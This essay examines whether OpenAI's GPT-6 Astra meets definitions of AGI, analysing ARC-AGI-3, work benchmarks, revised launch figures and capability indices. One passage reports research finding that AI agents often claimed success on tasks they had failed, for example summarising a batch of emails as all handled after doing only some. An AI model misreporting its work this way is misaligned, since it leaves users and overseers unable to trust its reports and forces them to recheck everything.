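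These results make Astra's adapter score look less exceptional, because a model from July could already play the public games almost perfectly when the software around it gave it a good memory. Astra added a near-perfect result on games its developers had not seen, with settings OpenAI already used in its products. ARC Prize also tried Astra in an advanced harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict where the patrols would go. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, because the human testers had no such help.

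### Did laboratories train for the test?

Another commenter, replying to intenex, quoted Chollet's forecast from February, a month before ARC-AGI-3 came out. Chollet expected AI to saturate the benchmark in "about one year", and said "numbers will go up fast" if the big laboratories targeted it directly, as he believed they had done with ARC-AGI-2. Astra reached 99.9% about seven months later. After the launch, Chollet said that progress had been about twice as fast as he expected and that its speed would surprise many people.

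His forecast allowed for two explanations of a quick rise, so the rise alone doesn't show which is correct. Astra might be much better at learning unfamiliar games, or OpenAI might have given it a lot of practice on similar ones. OpenAI states in a footnote to its launch post that the changed settings "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3", but that applies to the harness, not to how OpenAI trained the model.

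ARC Prize has some safeguards against simple cheating. Its testing policy requires companies to agree not to retain the hidden games, and it compares scores on public and hidden games for signs that a model has seen too much of the benchmark. It accepts that some information may leak over time. These safeguards would not detect a company training its model on similar games it made itself.

The gap between Astra's two scores is some evidence against memorisation, because a model that had memorised the hidden games should have done well in both harnesses. But the gap doesn't rule out practice on similar games. A model that had practised with its reasoning preserved would also do very well with the adapter and worse without it. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI trained Astra this way, but it studied the benchmark closely enough in July to publish an article about it, and it had an obvious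 commercial interest in a high score.

The contest for outside programmers shows how much preparation can raise a score on ARC-AGI-3. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, using a program that runs offline. The contest has its own hidden games, so this score isn't directly comparable with Astra's 62.7%. But hardly anyone would call the program AGI, which is a reason not to treat a score in the sixties or seventies as proof of general ability.

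### OpenAI's changes to its launch figures

Readers saw different numbers for Astra partly because of the harness and partly because OpenAI kept editing the results in its launch post. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found the edits by comparing archived copies of the post for Fortune. OpenAI published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on September 3, withdrew it, and restored it later that afternoon with some different figures. OpenAI first told Fortune that a bug had caused the withdrawal, then that an internet outage had, and finally that it couldn't disclose the reason but that it was unrelated to the benchmark figures.

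The last column below gives the figures that OpenAI eventually restored or kept. The hallucination rate, which is how often a model makes things up on an internal OpenAI test, is the only figure for which lower is better.

| Result | First version | Changed to | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
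| GPT-5.6 Sol, internal hacking test | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Astra, coding | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, health | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, health | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points and that the company had made fixes to make the numbers its best estimates. This is a poor defence of the hallucination rate, because readers can learn very little about how often Astra makes things up from a figure of 4.2% if it can be wrong by a few points.

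Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two researchers at Stanford University, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", which means running a test again under different conditions to get the highest score. They pointed out that this is quick and makes for better marketing. They also criticised the system card, the technical document that OpenAI published with the model, for giving "barely any details" about the hallucination test, not even the number of questions. On a test with 100 questions, the change from 4.2% to 2% would be about two answers and might well be chance, but on one with 10,000 it would be about 220 answers and would need an explanation.

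Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was less suspicious. He told Forlini that the model version, harness and grading method are typically still changing in the last days before a launch, so some updates did not surprise him. He would like companies to state what has changed whenever they revise a score.

The Next Web thought the changes mostly favoured Astra. But doubling Sol's score on the hacking test made Astra's lead look smaller, and the revised health scores helped Anthropic. OpenAI has also reversed the largest changes. This looks more like confusion than a plan to inflate Astra's results, although many people will have read the post while the more flattering figures were up.

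The ARC-AGI-3 score also changed, from 98.6% in a draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch to 99.9% in the published post. OpenAI seems to have replaced one genuine result with a better one. In ARC Prize's results, Astra scored 98.6% in the adapter at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort. OpenAI states in the post that it reports the highest score at any effort level, so the change followed its stated rules, but choosing the best of several runs will usually exaggerate a model's ability a little.

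### Why ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI

ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but said it was not claiming the model was AGI, mainly because the games are much simpler and more predictable than the real world. Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as The Next Web reported. Knoop's wording does not rule out that Astra is AGI, but it puts the burden of proof on those who claim it is.

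ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to release in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it targets an "invention gap", meaning tasks that require a system to create new ideas instead of applying known ones.

Newer models have overtaken GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. Faisal reports that, in results ARC Prize published on December 4, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a provider adapter and 70.3% in the Standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% in the Standard harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest Standard score, 81.2%.

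With adapters, the benchmark is saturated and can no longer separate the best models. The Standard harness still separates them, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is almost 11 points behind Fable 5.2 there. ARC Prize expects a future AGI to solve the games in this harness, but no model has yet come close to a perfect score in it.

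## Can current models do most economically valuable work?

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system learns unfamiliar games, but OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by paid work. OpenAI published three scores for Astra on broad tests of such work: 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The first two scores include credit for tasks Astra did not finish, and OpenAI gave no human score for any of the three tests.

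### What the Charter's definition requires

The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system is highly autonomous if people can give it a job and get finished work back without steering it. It may ask questions, as a good employee would, but it isn't highly autonomous if someone has to check every figure, because that person is still doing part of the job.

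To show that a system outperforms humans, a tester has to give both the same tasks and compare the quality of the results, and preferably the time and cost as well. To show that it does so at most economically valuable work, the tester also needs a sample of tasks that represents the work done across the economy. A tester can't estimate what share of all work a model can do from tasks chosen because models do badly on them.

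Whether Astra meets OpenAI's definition could depend on whether physical work counts, which OpenAI doesn't specify in the Charter. An ordinary reader would take "work" to include nursing, cooking and laying bricks, and Astra has no body. Suppose work done on a computer makes up 60% of the value of all paid work. A system without a body would then have to outperform people at five sixths of that work to reach half of the total. If computer work makes up less than half, the system couldn't reach half even by outperforming people at all of it. OpenAI could reasonably reply that it meant only work done on a computer, but that definition is easier to meet than the one it published.

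The main work benchmarks all use the easier definition. Agents' Last Exam, the broadest of them, leaves out industries whose core work isn't digital. So even a perfect score on it wouldn't prove that a model meets the Charter's standard of "most" economically valuable work, on the ordinary reading of "most".

### Finished work and partial credit

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes a test of 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. In one, the agent must file an expense claim by reading the company's guidelines, finding the right amounts among messy receipts, matching them to bank charges and copying the employee's details from an old report. An email that changes the claim arrives while the agent works. When the agent stops, software checks the result against a list of requirements, which averages about 27 per task.

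There are two ways to turn these checks into a score. If task *i* earns a score *sᵢ* between 0 and 1, and there are *N* tasks, then, in the definitions that *RSIAgent* (2026) sets out,

Partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

Full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

An agent that prepares an expense claim correctly except for entering last year's account code might earn 26 of 27 points, even though the accounts department would send the claim back. The task would add 0.96 to the sum for the partial score and nothing to the count of completed tasks.

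Astra's 72.6% is a partial score on a subset of 82 tasks that can run without internet access. An agent could score about 73% by finishing 60 of the tasks and failing the rest completely, or by getting 73% of the way through every task and finishing none. OpenAI's launch post labels the score as partial but does not give Astra's completion rate.

Claude Opus 5's scores allow a rough estimate of how many tasks Astra would finish. OpenAI lists Opus 5's partial score as 70.2%, and a leaderboard summary on the page for Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* puts its full completion at 44.3% on the 108-task test. If Astra had the same ratio of finished tasks to partial credit, it would finish about 46%. But the ratio varies between models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both had partial scores of about 49%, yet GPT-5.5 finished 13.0% of the tasks and Opus 4.7 finished 18.2%. Astra's actual figure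 could therefore easily be several points higher or lower.

The same problem affects *Agents' Last Exam*. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built it by asking more than 250 professionals for projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. The tasks include reconstructing a company's accounts, simulating how plastic fills a mould and working out legal fees from a billing register. Software usually compares the agent's work with the expert's, which the agent can't see. Some tasks also have a condition the agent must meet to score at all. For example, a planned route for a cutting tool gets zero if the tool would hit something, however accurate the rest of the plan is.

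The 59.3% that OpenAI published for Astra on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* is an average score that includes partial credit. The test's leaderboard gives the same average but also shows that Astra fully completed only 34.2% of the tasks, and 10.5% of those in the hardest group. OpenAI did not mention partial credit for this test in its table, and Business Standard repeated the 59.3% without the lower figure. Readers could easily have thought that Astra finished about three fifths of the tasks rather than about a third.

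Scores have risen since. Astra completed 42.6% of a revised set of 122 tasks, but this score is not directly comparable with its earlier result because the tasks changed. GPT-6.2 Astra now leads on the revised set with 47.5%, according to Snorkel AI, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.2. The best models still leave more than half of the tasks unfinished or partly wrong.

Astra's lowest score is on AutomationBench, but it is in one sense its most impressive because the test gives no partial credit. The software company Zapier built the test around simulated versions of 47 business applications. In one example from *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), a video meeting clashes with a calendar event. The agent has to find the company's policy in a spreadsheet, decide which meeting takes priority, mark the other as rescheduled and post a summary with both meetings' identification numbers.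 If one number is wrong, the agent fails the task. *AssetForge* (2026) confirms that the official score counts only complete success on the first attempt.

The best model scored 9.9% on AutomationBench in April 2026. In September, Astra scored 41.4%, more than double GPT-5.6 Sol's 18.1%. This is strong evidence of progress, although OpenAI reported Astra's score itself and did not specify whether it used Zapier's public tasks or the harder private ones.

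### Does Astra outperform people?

A score of 41.4% is hard to judge without knowing how office workers would do on the same tasks, and Shepard and Salimans published scores only for models. They did show that the tasks are possible, because even a small model solved 80% to 100% of them with a hint sheet explaining where to look, but that result doesn't show how well a person would do without hints.

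The tasks are also unusually hard. Zapier based them on workflows that its customers had trouble setting up, then added misleading records and ambiguous names to any that models solved too easily. On a separate set of simple workflows with clear instructions, the same small model scored 97%. Astra's 59% failure rate on AutomationBench therefore doesn't mean that it would fail at 59% of office work.

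While building OSWorld 2.0, the researchers had two people complete each task, and they revised or removed tasks that proved ambiguous or impossible. This shows that the tasks can be done, but not how often a competent person new to the task would meet all 27 requirements on the first try, and many people make mistakes on expense claims. The standard in Agents' Last Exam is one expert's finished work, which another expert given the same instructions might not match. Astra's completion rates are too low to support a claim that it outperforms people, but they can't refute that claim without human scores for comparison.

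GDPval, OpenAI's own test, comes closest to the comparison required by the Charter. According to *DAYJOB* (2026), a paper on another work benchmark, GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Experts compare a model's work with a human professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it reported that the model beat or tied with professionals in 70.9% of these comparisons.

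That result is better evidence for an AGI claim than any of Astra's work scores. But ties count as successes, and each task involves producing a single piece of work, such as a presentation or a spreadsheet, from materials the tester has already gathered. The tasks therefore leave out finding out what needs doing, which in many jobs takes longer than the work itself.

Astra has no GDPval score from OpenAI, but the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested it on GDPval-AA v2, the firm's own version of the benchmark. Live Science reports that Astra ranked well below GPT-5.6 Sol but does not give the scores, so it's unclear how much worse its work was. The ranking weakens the case that Astra in particular crossed the Charter's threshold. It has less bearing on Brockman's looser suggestion that people will date AGI to "about this time", which doesn't depend on Astra alone.

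The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real projects from the freelance site Upwork. Human graders judge whether a client would accept the agent's work in place of the freelancer's. *DAYJOB* gives the best agent's success rate as 2.5%. But that figure comes from the first round of testing in 2025, so it is a poor guide to what Astra could do, and OpenAI's launch post doesn't include a newer one.

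More specialised tests show how uneven the latest models are. In the tax test of Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, an agent has to look through a client's records and notice problems the client may have missed. Astra passed 4.8% of attempts, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8%. A pass requires 95% of the available marks, and we don't know how many human accountants would get that. Astra came first on MBABench 2.0, a test of building financial models in spreadsheets, with only 15.8%.

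| Test | Astra's result | What the score counts | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, offline subset | 72.6%, reported by OpenAI | Partial credit | Working time, no success rate |
| Agents' Last Exam, first version | 59.3%, reported by OpenAI and Snorkel AI | Partial credit | An expert's finished work is the standard |
| Agents' Last Exam, first version | 34.2%, reported by Snorkel AI | Full completion | As above |
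| AutomationBench | 41.4%, reported by OpenAI | Full completion | None |
| GDPval | Not in OpenAI's launch post | Experts' preferences | Direct and blind |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Below GPT-5.6 Sol, tested by Artificial Analysis | Relative ranking | None in Live Science's report |
| Remote Labor Index | Not in OpenAI's launch post | Work a client would accept | A freelancer's finished work is the standard |

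Astra has a clearer advantage in speed and price. OpenAI estimates that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on the OSWorld subset, less than half the median time for a skilled person on the full test. Snorkel AI puts the cost of Astra's run on Agents' Last Exam at $1,100, or about $7.50 per task, for projects that would cost a client hundreds or thousands of dollars. A firm could afford many failures at that price if it could recognise them cheaply.

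### Can anyone leave it unsupervised?

Failures are often hard to recognise. Shepard and Salimans found that models usually reported success on tasks they had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 72% of its failures and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%. In a typical case, an agent had twelve emails to process, handled some correctly and then wrote a summary as if it had done them all. These results are for models from the spring, and Astra may report its failures more accurately, but users who can't trust a model's report of success have to check all its work.

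Reliability matters more as jobs get longer. Suppose a job has ten steps, an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and a mistake in any step ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting the whole job right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. To get the whole job right 95% of the time, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

Real steps are rarely independent. An agent that misreads the expense policy at the start may get every later step wrong for the same reason. If an agent always got either all ten steps right or all ten wrong, the whole job would succeed 95% of the time. An agent can also notice and correct a mistake, which raises the odds, although the models in *OSWorld 2.0* spent less than 7% of their effort on recovery and repair. Later steps can be harder because there is more to remember, which lowers the odds. None of the models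 whose results *OSWorld 2.0* broke down by task length completed a task that would take a person more than 163 minutes, but those models were all older than Astra.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how a model's success rate changes with the length of a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) describes the method. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, then has a model attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve to the results to find the model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A horizon of two hours means that the model has an even chance of completing tasks that take skilled people two hours, though the model itself might need only ten minutes.

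Few employers would accept work that was wrong half the time, so METR also calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes.

If every minute of a task carried the same independent risk of failure, a model with a 50% horizon *T* would complete a task of length *t* with probability 0.5^(t/T). Setting this to 0.8 gives *t* ≈ 0.32*T*, so the 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 should have been about 93 minutes. The measured figure was less than a third of that, so length alone evidently doesn't explain the failures. The model failed some short tasks and completed some long ones, so a manager couldn't safely assume that it could do a half-hour job.

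AutomationBench supports the same conclusion. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost identical scores, but Gemini failed 71% of the tasks that Opus solved. A firm that learns which tasks one model can handle may have to relearn this when it switches models.

METR's tasks can no longer measure the time horizons of the strongest models. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, and estimating it requires plenty of tasks long enough that the model fails them. METR already had too few for Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon could have been anywhere from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Newer models complete more of the long tasks, which leaves even fewer failures to fit a curve to. Writing longer tasks is expensive because METR has to find skilled people to spend days on each one. OpenAI's launch post gives no METR time horizon for Astra. Even a reliable horizon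 would mostly describe well-defined software tasks, which are a small part of the economy.

*READY or Not* (2026), a paper about using AI agents in companies, argues that work benchmarks mainly measure whether an agent can get the work done and how well, and reveal much less about whether a company can rely on it. In an example from *OSWorld 2.0*, an agent can upload a software project while also exposing a secret access key that someone had left in one of the files. A test that checked only for the upload would count this as a success, but the company would have to replace the key and find out who had seen it.

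### What has happened in workplaces

If AI systems outperformed people at most work and firms used them widely, the effects should be visible in output, profits and employment. Most of the evidence so far is about models older than Astra, and it shows wide use with small effects. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. However, a firm can count as using AI even if it uses it very little, and the executives themselves used it for an average of an hour and a half a week.

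Profits show a similar pattern. In PwC's *29th Global CEO Survey* (2026), 56% of chief executives said AI had neither raised their revenue nor lowered their costs, while 12% said it had done both. These are executives' impressions rather than audited figures. Executives could underestimate the benefits if employees use AI without telling anyone, or overestimate them if they have just spent a great deal on AI.

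Software developers adopted AI earlier than most workers, and their records show why activity is a poor measure of output. Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, reported in 2025 that developers on teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more code changes but completed only 21% more tasks. Each change also took much longer to review. Faros found no clear improvement for the companies as a whole.

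Developers can misjudge the benefit too. In METR's randomised experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. That result is now out of date. METR's follow-up in February 2026 suggested a speed-up, but the estimate was uncertain, partly because some developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI.

There is some evidence that AI has affected jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records to show that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations had not seen a similar fall. This fits the idea that AI does the simpler tasks that firms give to beginners, but doing those tasks is a long way from outperforming people at most work. Some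 of the fall may have other causes, such as overhiring by technology firms during the pandemic.

One reading of this evidence is that the models lack some of the abilities that jobs require. If an agent finishes a third or a half of its tasks and often can't tell which ones, someone still has to find the mistakes, so it saves less labour than you would expect from its scores. The software figures support this reading, because slow adoption explains less in software than it would in a hospital or a bank. Developers can start using a new model within hours and usually have tests to check its work.

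The other reading is that firms take years to make use of what the models can already do. They have to give an agent access to their systems, decide who is responsible for its mistakes and redesign jobs around it. The best score on AutomationBench quadrupled in five months, and few large companies can change how they work in that time. Another explanation for the gap between benchmark scores and economic impact, from Sun and colleagues, is that researchers have mostly been testing the wrong things. If so, high scores on older tests were never good evidence that a model could do a job.

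Both readings are probably partly right, and the economic data can't yet distinguish between them for Astra. Slow adoption would not count against the Charter claim, which is about ability. But if adoption is slow, the evidence for Astra's ability at work has to come from tests, and Astra doesn't finish most of the harder jobs in those tests.

OpenAI's revenue stayed roughly flat in the autumn after Astra's launch. If Astra outperformed staff at most work for a few dollars per task, firms that noticed would have a very strong reason to buy as much of it as they could. The flat revenue is only weak evidence against that claim, since customers may have bought a similar model from Anthropic, and even an eager buyer would need more than three months to reorganise a department.

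## Do wider tests of general ability agree with the claim?

Games and office work each cover only part of what people mean by general intelligence. A wider check on Brockman's claim would need results from a single model on memory, perception, social understanding and many other abilities. No such set existed a week after Astra's launch, so the AGI Society collected the published results and compared them with the tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. Other groups combine many tests into one score. On those measures, Astra ranked at or near the top in September, roughly in line with the trend of the previous two years.

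### The AGI Society's comparison

For its September 10 report, the AGI Society listed proposed tests and frameworks and looked for evidence about Astra relevant to each. It ran no tests itself. Astra had results on ARC-AGI-3 and on tests of mathematics, computer use, office work, programming and academic knowledge. The Society counted these as evidence about several proposed components of general intelligence, but noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on others.

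Many of the older proposals test whether a machine can perform a particular feat. In the Coffee Test, suggested by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In the Robot Student Test, it has to enrol at a university and earn a degree the same way other students do. In Nils Nilsson's Employment Test, machines have to do the jobs people do for pay, which is close to the definition in OpenAI's Charter. The Society also listed established tests in robotics, self-driving cars and automated laboratory work.

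Astra can't attempt the Coffee Test without a robot to control. How much this matters depends on whether general intelligence includes physical skill. A paralysed person couldn't make the coffee either, and nobody would doubt their intelligence for that reason. But they could probably tell someone else how to find the cups in an unfamiliar kitchen, and it would be fairer to test whether Astra could do the same.

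The Society relied on earlier GPT models for the two oldest kinds of test on its list. One is Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a typed conversation. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes a 2025 study in which people talked for five minutes with both a person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, then guessed which was human. They chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a persona. The other is the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by producing something its designers can't explain. This standard is hard to apply to modern AI because developers can rarely explain in detail how a large model produced even an ordinary sentence.

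The Society warned elsewhere in its report against crediting Astra with what other systems have done, and that caution also applies to GPT-4.5's performance in five-minute conversations. A newer model can probably do as well, but newer models don't improve at everything, and Astra did worse than its predecessor on several independent tests.

The Society concluded that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told Information Age that there will probably never be a single test, because AGI is meant to be general. He says ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems) and how efficiently a system adapts. Walsh's argument against a single test is convincing for any one task, but a broad set of tests could still sample the range of abilities, as school-leaving exams do. Researchers have proposed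 several ways to organise such a set.

### Astra on DeepMind's grid

The Google DeepMind scheme that separates performance from generality, published in 2023 as "Levels of AGI", has five levels of performance above "no AI":

| Level | Performance compared with people |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
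| Expert | At least as good as the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

"Skilled" refers to people who have the skill being tested, so a tester would compare a model's French with that of French speakers. To earn a general rating, a system has to perform at the given level across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In 2023, DeepMind's researchers rated ChatGPT as Emerging and placed no system at any higher level of general AI. They thought Competent came closest to what most people meant by AGI.

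Astra has a strong case for a rating of at least Competent on ARC-AGI-3. With OpenAI's memory features, it used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who finished them. Most other tasks can't be rated on the grid this way, because a percentile requires scores from many people on the same task, and the main work benchmarks don't have them. DeepMind's researchers also didn't settle what share of tasks a system must master to earn a level. Astra could be a Competent AGI despite some serious gaps if the share is "most", but the regressions and unfinished office tasks count heavily against it if the share is "nearly all". So Astra is at least an Emerging AGI, as ChatGPT was, and Competent is plausible but unproven.

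Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* is less hesitant. The consultancy judges that Astra meets its own definition of "competent AGI", and accuses independent critics of changing their standard for AGI to something closer to superintelligence. Forrester deserves some credit for using a definition it wrote before Astra appeared. But DeepMind defines "competent" differently, so meeting Forrester's definition doesn't mean that Astra meets DeepMind's.

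### Ten abilities and one score

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a well-educated adult. They went further than DeepMind by giving models a total score out of 100, with 10 points for each of ten cognitive abilities. Their list of abilities is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which comes from about a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Most major clinical tests of human intelligence now follow the theory at least loosely.

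Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* gave the totals as 27% for GPT-4 and 58% for GPT-5. The researchers later lowered GPT-5's total to 57%, which breaks down as follows:

| Ability, out of 10 points | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
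| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Those scores predate Astra, but they suggest that its best-known results could raise the total only slightly under this definition. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, because the standard is an educated adult, not a research mathematician, so Astra's much better mathematics would add nothing. If its success on ARC-AGI-3 earned it full marks for on-the-spot reasoning, that would add three points. A large rise would have to come from sight, hearing, speed and, above all, memory.

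GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, the ability to learn something new and remember it in a later session. Astra's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, don't change as people use it either. Astra invents a useful shorthand during a game of ARC-AGI-3, but Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) points out that it discards the shorthand afterwards and can't build on it in later tasks.

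Software can save notes between sessions, and Brockman considers that good enough. Hendrycks and colleagues treated a very long conversation history as a workaround that can hide a missing ability. It should be possible to test who is right in a given case by teaching the system a new card game on Monday, playing a hundred hands, and checking on Friday whether it plays as well as it did when it stopped. Saved notes would preserve the rules but might not preserve what the system had learned about playing well.

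The blog post *A bad definition of AGI* objects that the test would reject some real AGIs. It describes a hypothetical AGI, called tineAI, that would fail the test as written, and suggests that every possible AGI might consist of several separable parts. If so, it would be a mistake to mark Astra down just because its memory is in separate software. The post also asks whether the paper claims that some AGIs would score 100% or that all would. This is a fair question, because a test that only some AGIs can pass might be useful but can't define the term.

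### What a missing ability does to the total

Suppose a system scores 100% on eight equally weighted abilities and zero on the other two. Its ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is

(8 × 100 + 2 × 0) / 10 = 80%

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the whole result zero:

(100⁸ × 0²)^(1/10) = 0%

Under the arithmetic mean, excellent hearing can make up for having no memory, and a headline could describe the system as 80% of the way to AGI. The geometric mean prevents this compensation, but it is extremely sensitive near zero. If one lucky answer in a hundred on each test raised the system's scores on its two weak abilities from zero to 1%, its arithmetic mean would barely change, but its geometric mean would rise from 0% to about 40%.

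A system that was perfect at everything except durable memory, which it lacked entirely, would have an arithmetic mean of 90% and a geometric mean of zero. On a strict reading, it would also fail the definition. Yet some people with severe amnesia can't form lasting new memories, and we don't say that they lack general intelligence, though they usually need help with daily life. Such a system might be an excellent translator, because each document comes with most of what a translator needs, but a poor manager, because a manager has to remember what staff agreed last month and notice that it hasn't happened.

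### A profile without a total

Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, avoids having to choose how to average scores by reporting a separate result for each of ten abilities: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Metacognition is knowledge of one's own thinking, such as recognising that you don't know an answer. Executive functions include planning and resisting a tempting wrong move. Testers would give the same tasks to AI systems and a representative sample of adults, then show where each system falls in the human range for each ability.

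Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, contrasted Huang's claim on the Fridman podcast with recent papers that concluded AGI had not arrived and proposed new ways to measure it. Most of DeepMind's profile would be blank for Astra. ARC-AGI-3 measures learning, reasoning and planning, but only through one kind of game. None of the results the AGI Society named directly measures social cognition.

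A test by Artificial Analysis gives some evidence about metacognition. It asks models difficult factual questions and, when a model doesn't get one right, records whether it gave a wrong answer or admitted that it didn't know. The Next Web reports that wrong answers fell from 92% of these cases for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for Astra. This is a large improvement, but Astra still often answered when it should have admitted ignorance. Without human scores on the same questions, we can't tell whether Astra is in the human range.

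Disagreement among these tests doesn't rule out that AGI has arrived. Huxiu argues that it does, because people would stop arguing if a system had really crossed the threshold. But a system could clearly meet one definition while people who prefer another kept objecting, and people would probably keep arguing for a while even about a system that met every definition.

### Did Astra break the trend?

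Combined indices can't settle which definition is right, but they can show whether Astra was an unusually large step. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index places models on one scale using dozens of benchmarks, even if no model has taken all of them. It treats benchmarks somewhat like exam questions of varying difficulty. In simplified form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

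Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. Epoch finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the published scores, so success on a hard benchmark raises a model's estimated capability more than success on an easy one does.

GPT-4 scores about 126 on this scale, GPT-5 scores 150 and Astra scores 167. Epoch estimates that the best score has recently risen by 14 to 15 points a year. At 14 points a year, it would have risen from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to about 165 by the time Astra came out. Astra scored around two points more than that, which is less than two months of progress. The software company MindStudio noted that Astra beat the previous high of 163. That four-point gain is about three months of progress at the usual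 pace.

Epoch found that the best score had grown about 90% faster after April 2024 than before it, so Astra continued an already steep trend. The scale also has no mark for human level. A steady trend can still cross a threshold, but the index gives no particular reason to date the AGI era from Astra rather than from the model before or after it. Brockman had allowed for any of the three.

### The Artificial Analysis index

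When Astra came out, Artificial Analysis found no overall gain over GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models scored 61 on its Intelligence Index, which averages results from a range of tests. Goldstuck reports in *AI is now superior to humans* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was also ahead of Astra. On the firm's separate index for coding agents, Astra scored 67, level with two Claude models and three points behind Fable 5.1.

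The total was flat, but scores on individual tests moved in both directions. The Next Web reports that Astra gained about 80 points on long knowledge-work projects and lost about the same on a test weighted towards economically valuable tasks. Both tests use Elo ratings, which come from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 80 points means that judges would prefer the higher-rated model's work about 61% of the time. The second test is probably GDPval-AA v2, where Astra ranked well below Sol. If so, judges would have preferred Astra's work to Sol's about 39% of the time. Astra also did worse at banking support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning about very long documents, and cost about 75% more per task on the index.

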